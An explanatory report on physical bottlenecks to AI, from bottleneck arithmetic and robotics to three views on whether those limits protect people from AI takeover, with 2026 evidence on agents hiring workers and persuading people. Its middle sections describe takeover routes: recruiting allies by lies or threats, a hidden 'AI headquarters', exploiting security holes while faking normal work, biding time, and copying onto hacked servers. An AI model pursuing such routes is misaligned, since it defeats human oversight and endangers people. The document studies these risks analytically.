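# Physical limits on what AI systems can do: robots, manufacturing, energy and materials, and how risk changes as these limits loosen

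## How an AI system acts on the physical world, and what limits it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that runs on computers, mostly in large data centres. Its output is information, such as text, program code, pictures, design files or commands to other machines. Much of what people hope for or fear from AI, including new medicines, cheap goods, weapons and the loss of human control over events, depends on more than information. Very little of it happens until people or machines move, make, power or test physical objects. Researchers disagree about how much this need slows AI systems down and how long it will continue to do so.

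Much of the dispute concerns systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions; the useful one for physical limits is an AI system that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. This definition does not include physical work, so an AGI could do all of an engineer's calculations and still have no way to tighten a bolt. A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. An AI takeover would mean AI systems gaining lasting control over the world against the will of people, which need not involve human extinction. To gain and keep that control, AI systems would have to contend with power stations, warehouses and armed people, so physical limits matter to the risk of catastrophe as well as to economics.

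### From a design to a part in place

Suppose a steel bracket that holds a pump in a bottling plant has cracked, and the manager asks an AI system to solve the problem. The system first needs data on the spacing of the bolt holes, the weight of the pump, how hard it shakes, and the cleaning chemicals that reach the metal. Drawings may hold some of this. A technician has to collect the rest with calipers and a phone camera, because the system cannot replace a measurement that nobody took with reasoning. Such gaps are common in hands-on work. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Qin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientific practitioners about their laboratory and field work, and found that AI was hard to use there and lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people hold in practice and do not write down.

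The AI system then chooses the shape, alloy, thickness and supplier. This is the only step it can carry out with its own computers alone, because it only requires computation.

An AI system can place an order only if someone has given it the authority to spend and an account with credit in it. A machine shop must also be willing to take the job, and in a food plant a person probably has to approve the material. The shop needs a free milling machine, steel plate, cutting tools and electricity. The plate comes from a steelworks, which needs furnaces and its own supply of ore, scrap and energy.

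The milling machine cuts metal using actuators, which are devices that turn signals into physical action, such as motors, valves, grippers and robot arms. Where no actuator is available, a person has to clamp the plate, deburr the edges, drive the van, shut off the pump and replace the old bracket. How soon robots could do this work is disputed. The new bracket then has to hold up in use, and if the old one took three months to crack, it will take about three months to find out whether the new one is better.

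Even a much more capable system would need people and equipment to make the bracket. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It has no body, but it can order materials, direct people, and control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Such a system could set most of the bracket job in motion with a few messages and a payment. Paying extra would move the order to the front of the shop's queue, but cutting the steel would take just as long.

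### Ignorance, shortage and refusal

Three things can stop an AI system from getting the bracket made, and arguments about AI often fail to distinguish them. The system may not know what to build. There may not be enough of something it needs. Or there may be enough, but the system lacks the permission or the means to get it.

Intelligence helps most directly when the obstacle is ignorance. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s. It took another 25 years for people to realise that they could use it to edit genes, and he attributes the delay to the lack of that idea. But some ignorance can only be reduced by measurement. In another of his examples, particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically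 better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Shortage is different. A perfect bracket design does nothing for a plant whose only supplier has a six-week queue. Here intelligence works indirectly, by getting more out of the machines that exist or by planning more of them, and building more takes time. (How much time, once machines can build machines, depends on how fast an automated industry could grow.)

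People can limit what an AI system does by refusing to cooperate. A supplier may ask for proof of identity, a regulator may forbid the product, or an owner may say no. Amodei says regulation or misplaced fear has reduced the effect of technologies that work, including nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. A misaligned AI might lie, steal or bribe someone to get around a refusal, in which case rules would constrain it only as far as locks and people enforced them.

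Progress against one of these obstacles is weak evidence of progress against the other two. A person with a complete reactor design still needs uranium. Even when a government controls uranium well, people still know how to design reactors, and they will keep that knowledge if the controls fail.

### Why a bottleneck caps the value of intelligence

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage sets the pace of a process, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. The arithmetic of bottlenecks comes from a rule about added hardware that the computer designer Gene Amdahl published in 1967. Under this rule, the part of a task that cannot benefit from an improvement limits the speedup of the whole (*Amdahl Limits On AI*, Semiconductor Engineering).

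Let s be the share of a project's time that nothing can speed up, and let everything else go k times faster. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes s + (1 − s)/k, which gives

gain = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero, and the gain approaches 1/s but never exceeds it.

Take a project of 100 weeks, of which 30 are physical work and 70 are thinking. If thinking goes 100 times faster, the 70 weeks become 0.7 and the project takes 30.7 weeks, a gain of about 3.3 times. Infinitely fast thinking would save only the remaining 0.7 weeks. Most of the benefit in fact arrives early, since thinking 10 times faster already brings the project down to 37 weeks. After that, a manager who found a way to halve the physical work would gain far more than one who bought a cleverer machine. The result depends heavily on s:

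| Share of time that cannot speed up | Gain if the rest goes 10 times faster | Gain if the rest goes 100 times faster | Ceiling (1/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

People who expect AI to change the physical world slowly tend to put their own field near the top of that table. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30 percent of what holds back commercial aviation. The rest is prototypes, thousands of hours of physical tests, regulators, supply chains, and fleets that cost hundreds of billions of dollars to replace. That puts s at 70 percent and the gain at about 1.4 times. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a research project, so doing both 100 times faster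 would shorten the project by less than 5 percent. Both calculations are correct, but their results depend on the shares, which are guesses, and Duraisamy calls his own analysis simplistic.

Economists have a more general version, which shows how much rides on one further assumption. It gives output Y from labour L and capital K (machines, buildings and equipment):

Y = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

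Here α is the weight on labour, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay on AI research, uses this formula to define a hard bottleneck as one where ρ is below zero, so that with capital fixed, output has a ceiling no matter how much labour is added. If L stands for thinking and K for physical work, setting α to 0.7 and ρ to −1 exactly reproduces the 100-week project, including its ceiling of 3.3. If ρ is −0.5, the ceiling rises to about 11, and if ρ is zero or above, there is no ceiling. Someone can therefore accept that physical work is a bottleneck without knowing how much it limits output.

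The same thing happens in software, where the scarce physical input is time on computer chips. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, which makes 900 times the mental labour. The researchers thought computing power for experiments would probably be the bottleneck. They also thought AI labour could probably draw significantly more insight from the same chips, and the case against the 1/s cap starts from this second view.

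### Finding a shorter route

The cap applies only while the plan stays fixed, and a capable planner can change it. Say the 30 weeks of physical work are five six-week rounds of building and testing a prototype. A better designer might need only two rounds. Physical work would then take 12 weeks and the whole project 12.7, a speedup of nearly 8 times, compared with a ceiling of 3.3 under the old plan. Even the bracket test can be shortened, since a vibration table can reproduce months of shaking in a few days.

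*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that speeding up one part of a process leaves the total time limited by the other parts. For example, if a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback, a car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, which is only 2.5 times faster, because the hour in the shop remains. But the page argues that intelligence lets a reasoner learn more from each experiment, run faster experiments, and run more of them in parallel.

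Running tasks in parallel has limits too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* uses the example of researchers trying to improve a robot factory. They have to identify a change, install it and test it, probably several times, and each round depends on the one before. Adding researchers does not shorten that sequence unless they have technology for dividing it up, such as a simulator of the production line accurate enough for parallel tests. Better tools, including better robots, might later let them rebuild the factory much faster, but somebody has to build those tools first, at the old speed.

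That last point seems to reconcile the two sides. Intelligence can shrink s, but part of the shrinking is itself physical work that takes its own time. The serious disagreement is about how fast s falls and where it stops, and calculating a single ceiling from today's methods cannot settle either question.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei puts the idea in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence": how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. His comparison is an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. He offers a list, which he calls a guess, of five factors that limit intelligence or that intelligence needs beside it:

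- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals run at a fixed pace, so do hardware and conversations with people, and many experiments have to follow one another in sequence.
- The need for data, as with the particle physicists.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- Constraints from humans, which include laws, clinical trial requirements, habits and the behaviour of governments.
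- Physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that computation needs for each bit it erases.

He rejects both the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days and the view that it would add very little. He argues that, over time, intelligence "routes around" the other factors, though it can't change physical laws. For example, an AI system might develop a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or help to reform the trial system.

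This framework is sensible, but it leaves open how fast it all happens and in what order, which Amodei himself calls the key question. He mentions building hardware as a practical limit, yet none of his five entries is a shortage of machines, metal or electricity, probably because his main subject is medicine rather than mass production. His list fits an AI system trying to develop one new drug, but a system trying to build ten million robots would run into these shortages first.

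### Software and mathematics in late 2026

AI systems have become very strong at work that involves almost no physical material. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs, completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Both companies were measuring themselves. In mathematics, where outsiders can check the results, the change looks even sharper. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) reported that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 open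 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since the nineteenth century. He found it with Claude's help, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

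Work on a proof can take one day because the test is also software, and dozens of people could run it at once. Drug development has no such test. Inc. Russia summarised several projects from Anthropic's first report on the subject. In one, Claude designed about 35,000 antibody variants in a month, largely by itself. In another, with a different company, an automated laboratory took ten weeks to make and test about 1,010 variants. A third went from an idea to encouraging results in mice in under 18 months, but trials in people cannot start before the end of 2028.

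Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions, is consistent with this. Its figures appear in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary. Researchers hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks that score lowest for AI capability, which includes most physical tasks. In scenarios that the study does not present as forecasts, research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with present AI abilities, and rises at most 15 or 16 times if AI does every non-physical step. Under the simple formula, a ceiling of 15 or 16 corresponds to an s of 6 or 7 percent, though the study's own model may not be that simple. The gap between a doubling and that ceiling comes from non-physical work that AI systems do not yet do well enough, so in those two fields, at least, physical work is not yet the main limit.

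## Three views of how much physical limits protect people

People disagree about how far physical work would hold AI systems back if they did all the non-physical work, and whether the delay would make anyone safer. Holden Karnofsky, and separately Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, believe that AI systems could defeat humanity without bodies of their own. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect physical limits to hold for some years after AI systems can do most thinking, and then to fall quickly. Timothy B. Lee, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change outside the computer to stay slow for decades.

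### An AI system needs no body of its own

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky asks whether AI systems would defeat people if they turned on them together, and sets aside why they would do so. By defeat he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Other versions of the argument, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, rely on a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. It could design cheap, devastating weapons and avoid any plan that people might detect in time. Karnofsky takes this seriously but thinks the danger does not depend on it. The AI systems in his example are only as able as skilled people working remotely, but there are a great many of them.

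The number follows from a difference in cost. Training a system takes an enormous amount of computing, once, and running a copy afterwards takes far less. Karnofsky adapts figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He supposes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that each copy needs 10^14 operations per second to run. Then

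10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

so the computing that went into training could instead keep about 300 million copies working for a year. That is 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the US armed forces with their reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing, which might bring their number into the billions. His figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Changing that figure alone would leave 30 million copies, which is still a very large workforce. (He notes that using the report's central assumptions throughout would give more copies, not fewer.)

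He argues that AI systems' lack of bodies should give us little comfort. He imagines a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who set out to bring down civilisation here using only the internet. He says anyone who would worry about them should worry about a similar number of AI systems. The comparison is a good reminder of how much people already do through messages, payments and software. But unlike the people on the other planet, the AI systems would run in data centres that humans own, on electricity that humans supply, and someone could switch them off.

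Karnofsky answers that the AI systems would first need a safe base, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They could recruit people through lies, threats or honest promises of better treatment later. These allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the base might look like an ordinary trading firm from outside. Or the systems could exploit security holes at the company that runs them and fake the signs of normal work while using its servers for their own ends. If they already operated enough military drones, they might defend some territory, or make a deal with a government. Until they had a base, most of them would behave well, avoiding doomed attacks and waiting for a real chance, as people do in a country close to revolt. From the base they would make money, build factories and robots, and develop weapons, until governments hesitated to attack them as they hesitate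 to attack many small countries.

Keeping AI systems scarce might not help. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who described a world with plenty of computers but few AI systems running on them as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single system that broke into enough servers could copy itself onto them and face little competition.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a shorter account of how an AI system could act without hands in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI system that can talk to users can get them to act for it by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking, much as some crime bosses have run their organisations from prison. They point out that users protested in large numbers when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that had flattered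 them without any plan to win supporters. With internet access, an AI system could do whatever a remote worker or hacker can do. If it needed robots, it could hack them or persuade people to give it control, and AI companies might put it in charge of whole fleets of their own accord. Slower progress in AI would not remove this danger, because more robots would exist by the time a system was clever enough to take them over.

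Yudkowsky and Soares also go further than Karnofsky, writing that a superintelligence might need no robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. This claim depends on their belief that a good enough reasoner can learn a great deal from few experiments. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems still have to acquire property and build equipment, so physical limits affect how soon they could win. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, even that delay could be short.

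According to a review in Lawfare, their book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Karnofsky calls his scenarios speculative and asks readers not to count on any particular way of stopping AI systems, such as shutting down servers. His warning against relying on a single defence is fair, but describing possible scenarios does not show how likely any of them is. Most of his scenarios also require many AI systems to work together secretly while people watch for signs of trouble.

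### The limits hold for some years and then fall fast

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar argue that an industrial explosion would start later than an intelligence explosion and go more slowly at first. An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI systems at an increasing pace.

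It would start later because thinking is easier to automate than physical work. The jobs that matter most for improving AI are less varied. They also leave records, such as documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings, whereas someone has to pay to record how a plumber uses his hands. Tasks done entirely on a computer also avoid the wear, dirt and missing parts of a real workshop.

It would go more slowly partly because robots improve more slowly than AI does. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years and that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. For robots, they guess one to four years per doubling. Over six years, those rates would compound to a gain of at least 500 times for AI and between 3 and 64 times for robots. Each round also involves a longer delay. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful model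 as soon as it is trained, but would need years to produce millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design. A complex factory also takes longer to build than a model takes to train. Testing delays robot research too. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* points out that a computer is enough to test whether an automated AI researcher has improved, while better algorithms for robots need trials in the real world.

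In Davidson and Hadshar's scheme, growth begins with AI-directed labour, in which people do physical work on detailed instructions from an AI system. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that the system could advise each of them in real time, improve the process across a factory, and adjust plans during a large project. Since this requires progress only in AI systems' thinking, it could begin before robots are very capable. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three guesses: a factor of 2 for bringing ordinary workers closer to the best, 3 for bringing ordinary firms up to the level of the top ones, and 2 for office workers who move into manual jobs after AI systems take over their old ones. The product is 12, which they round to about ten times today's physical output.

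A tenfold increase in output seems a generous estimate. Some firms lag because their machines are older, which advice does not fix, and ten times the output would also need far more steel, energy and equipment. A smaller increase would still matter a lot if much of the extra output went into building robots.

People can only work so efficiently, so demand for more labour would then fund better robots. Robots would gradually take over until people did only the tasks where they had a strong advantage, and eventually none. Davidson and Hadshar picture a set of factories in which many kinds of actuator make parts for machines, which make parts for other machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because most existing equipment suits human workers, but later robots could have other shapes. Once the factories needed no human labour, adding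 robots would speed up robot production. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the first doubling would take about a year and later doublings would take less time.

Large machines would eventually reach a limit on how fast they can build things. Small ones can be quicker. Bacteria copy themselves faster than larger organisms do, and a small object has more surface for its volume, so it can take in more material for its weight. The last stage is therefore nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would build a very wide range of structures. This would include molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Nobody has yet achieved this in general form.

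The step from AI-directed people to robots needs the most defence. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defends it in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Lee in the magazine Asterisk. Manufacturers already produce humanoid robots by the thousand, and she thinks control software limits these robots more than hardware does. AI models became good at coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time, after developers trained them on a very broad range of material, and she expects something similar for physical tasks. Automation would also be profitable for companies such as TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, which is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she foresees. She thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems will be able to maintain and expand themselves without people.

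This view matters for takeover risk because it implies an interval between AI systems that can do most thinking and machines that can do most physical work. Davidson and Hadshar write that many routes to takeover depend on AI systems controlling new physical infrastructure, so a slower industrial explosion would give people more time. During that interval, people would still do the manual work and could refuse to do it. But they would also be getting used to following instructions from an AI system, possibly without knowing their purpose, and the AI systems Karnofsky describes could exploit that habit.

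The interval could also be much shorter or much longer. Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI systems might develop nanotechnology before there are many robots, and Cotra thinks that small, partly biological machines could come first. Physical limits would then protect people for little longer than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. The interval could be longer because growth without human labour requires machines to do every necessary step. If mining or repair still needed people, the number of people available would limit how fast production could grow, as the fixed 30 weeks did in the earlier calculation. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that people might also choose to keep some steps dependent on human labour.

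### The physical world stays slow for decades

Lee, who writes for Understanding AI, bases his side of the debate on machines that already work. Six years earlier, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They seemed useful and worked well, and he wrote that they would probably soon be everywhere. Starship is far bigger now, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee is not sure exactly why. He doubts the hardware needed a breakthrough, and suspects the delay came from a combination of the engineering work of making the robots more reliable and easier to repair, the human labour they still required, and thin profits.

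His other example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. About ten years ago its software handled 99 percent of cases correctly. People tried to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent, which meant cutting failures from one case in 100 to one in 10,000, but nobody could predict it well. The driving now basically works, but Waymo will still need years and capital to build factories and get regulatory approval before most taxis have no driver.

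A general-purpose robot would have to go through the same process, and it is much harder to build. Lee compares the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days. If a motor in the elbow wears out every week, no business will want the robot, even if its software is excellent. He also thinks robots are far from matching the human hand. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

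Until then, it will often make more sense to buy a simpler machine that does 90 percent of a task and have a person bring it the parts. Lee expects firms to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and hire people for the rest. This is a good reason to think industry will need people for a long time, but a weaker reason to expect slow growth. If a product took only 1 to 5 percent of the human labour it takes now, the same workforce could make 20 to 100 times as much, provided there were enough machines and materials.

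Knowledge may also be a limit. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because much of what the workers know is tacit. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems to do that work because it is profitable, and that very capable systems could relearn the rest by trial and error.

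Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Kapoor, a doctoral student there, focus more on institutions than on physical machinery. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they class AI with electricity and the internet, which they regard as normal technologies even though they transformed society. They expect the large effects of AI to take decades, because inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to adopt it happen at different speeds. In a talk of the same title, Narayanan divides adoption into two stages, using software as his example. Language models are the method and an AI code editor is the product. Individuals first use the editor to make simple apps, and wider adaptation later brings software tailored to each person.

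Physical industries face more delays. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the ones that people who hold this view expect: regulatory approval, questions of liability, changes in how firms work, and the time needed to build robots, factories and infrastructure.

In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. The results in software and mathematics from late 2026 therefore do not refute them. They argue that many limits on what an AI system can do lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Better software would not by itself make the responsible institutions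 agree on a replacement. They also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier technology had already made efficient, and to leave the bottleneck unchanged. Progress in AI might also face the same delay. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* interprets their essay as claiming that each new generation of AI has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one.

This is why Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. Capability is how well a system performs tasks, and power is how much it is in a position to change. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by the blogger dkalish, describes a figure from their essay that contrasts two accounts of how people might lose control of AI. In one, greater capability leads more or less inevitably to greater power. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that step, because institutions, incentives and rules help determine what a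 capable system can reach. A system with no budget, no network access and a watchful supervisor would have little power, however capable it was. Karnofsky would reply that it could steal access or persuade someone to grant it. The two sides' predictions differ here, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

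Kapoor and Narayanan's answer to misuse is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. Slow adoption was never their main argument about attacks, and in May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* explicitly acknowledges that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Defenders can still intervene at the physical steps of an attack. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, special equipment and tacit knowledge. Governments can require better screening of synthetic biology orders and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an AI system supplied the plan. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore give physical limits a more active role than Lee does, but the protection depends on governments taking these measures, and they say that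 the US government has done little so far.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, supporters of fast adoption expect future systems to adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems, which would make the history of earlier technologies a poor guide. Such systems could help reorganise an office, but it is less obvious how they would shorten the construction of a factory. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which systems repeatedly improve their own design. Claude's present share of Anthropic's research falls well short of recursive self-improvement,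 but it makes the possibility less remote than it seemed in September 2025.

### Where the three views part

Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Lee estimates when AI systems could do without people. When Cotra asked him about AI systems that directed people through cameras and earpieces, he agreed that they could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or longer before robots replaced everyone. He thought this would take tens of millions of people, and hoped they would not tolerate it. Karnofsky's AI headquarters could start with far fewer people. Someone could therefore accept everything Lee says about robots and still fear an AI takeover that relied on people for physical work.

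Each view also has a different weak point. Karnofsky's argument is much weaker if AI systems cannot protect a base from people who want to shut it down. The fast growth that Davidson and Hadshar describe won't happen if one essential step stays slow and nobody finds a way around it. Lee, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy, but physical limits would still give little protection if a small group with modest equipment could do enough damage. The table lists the answers that each view depends on, some of which its holders imply rather than state.

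| Question | AI systems need no bodies of their own | The limits hold for years, then fall fast | The physical world stays slow for decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much can AI systems get done through people and connected machines? | Enough to gain money, allies and a safe base | Enough to raise output several times over, until human bodies set the limit | A great deal in principle, but only while people cooperate |
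| How far can reasoning replace experiment? | Very far for Yudkowsky and Soares; Karnofsky needs less | Partly, so some technologies have to wait for more equipment | Not far, because much of the learning comes from real use |
| Can robots do the manual work? | People can do it at first | Yes, some years after AI systems can do most thinking | Not cheaply and reliably enough, and the last few percent of tasks will be hard |
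| How fast can factories make the machines? | Fast enough to equip a base, or existing machines are enough | Millions of robots within years | Mass production takes 10 to 20 years after a good prototype |
| Will energy, chips or raw materials run short? | Not before AI systems have enough computers to rival people in number | Not until there are vastly more robots than today | Probably, because new supply needs capital, permits and time |
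| How fast could a fully automated industry grow? | The rate matters little if people cannot stop it | It doubles in about a year at first, then faster | Full automation is too far off for the rate to matter soon |
| Does needing people restrain AI systems? | Not much, because a small number of allies is enough to begin | Yes, until robots replace them | Yes, for decades, because industry needs people in so many places |
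| What would cheap machine labour change in war, politics and misuse? | It adds to a danger that already exists without it | It quickly gives a large advantage to whoever controls the factories | It spreads slowly enough for institutions to build defences |

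## How much an AI system can get done through people and connected machines

Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Soares all assume that an AI system with an internet connection can get people and existing machines to do physical work for it. Parts of this assumption became testable in 2026. Companies let AI agents hire workers, researchers compared AI systems with professional persuaders, and agents in a government test pressured a stranger without being told to. The results support the assumption fairly well for small jobs done openly, and much less well for secret work or work that must continue for years.

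### Paying people

Customers can already hire people for most physical work, and they seldom have to explain why they want it done. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, sells this work directly to AI agents. An agent can use software to search workers' profiles, post a task and pay for it. The site holds the money until the worker has finished. By early December, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

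The number of profiles shows how many people want the work, but there seems to be far less work available. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them, though a person may have been behind some of these. The median pay was $25 per worker. The listings offered places for 12,049 workers in total, but workers had filled only 295. Nine listings, mostly for social media engagement, accounted for 194 of those. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of these showed no worker taken on. One of the two researchers tried a job that involved following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot, but received neither an acceptance nor payment. An Ars Technica reporter also earned nothing, according to *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

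By 31 May there were more listings, but they still didn't show much hiring by AI agents. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 779 real task listings, just under half of which required physical action. Almost all were on RentAHuman, and two rival markets had one listing between them. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. RentAHuman labelled the requester as human for 676 listings and as an agent or bot for only 72, which were posted using 20 different names. That probably undercounts agents, because in February the site had labelled nearly everything "human", including listings that software had posted.

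Some of the demand is for publicity. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an offer of $100 to stand in a crowd with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and heise online's *Rent a human* suggests that the nonsense tasks may be meant to generate hype. RentAHuman's description of itself on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, mentions data collection for robotics companies and an AI-managed laundromat, but gives no figures. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, advises against generalising from the February count until others have repeated it on more platforms and over a longer period.

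A shop in San Francisco provides better evidence of completed jobs. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, told an agent called Luna to open the shop and make a profit, and gave it $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, Luna found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them when they finished and left a review. It also found a contractor to build furniture, but before that it had tried to hire someone in Afghanistan, probably because it couldn't work a drop-down menu. Luna later advertised for staff and held about 20 video interviews with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time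 workers.

So people will do ordinary physical work for an AI system that pays them. But Luna had a sponsor, Andon Labs, which signed the lease and is the legal employer of everyone in the shop (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). An AI system acting against its developers' wishes would have no such company behind it. RentAHuman at first paid workers in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, and these may be enough for an errand. But a landlord, a bank or a tax office will usually want a legal name, so the AI system would have to steal one or find a person willing to lend theirs. The human allies Karnofsky describes would lend their names, which makes the first few allies far more valuable than later ones.

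A remote customer also has to find out whether anyone did the work. YeckehZaare found that 37 percent of listings asked for a photograph as proof and 31 percent asked for proof of the worker's identity. Workers can fake photographs, and checking them costs more money. Marketplaces could also refuse more of these jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings with one false alarm. RentAHuman had no such defences at the time.

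### Persuading and deceiving people

An AI system without money could try persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

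The human persuaders could win cash prizes. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI systems also moved opinion by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did and 8.2 points more than members of the public did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

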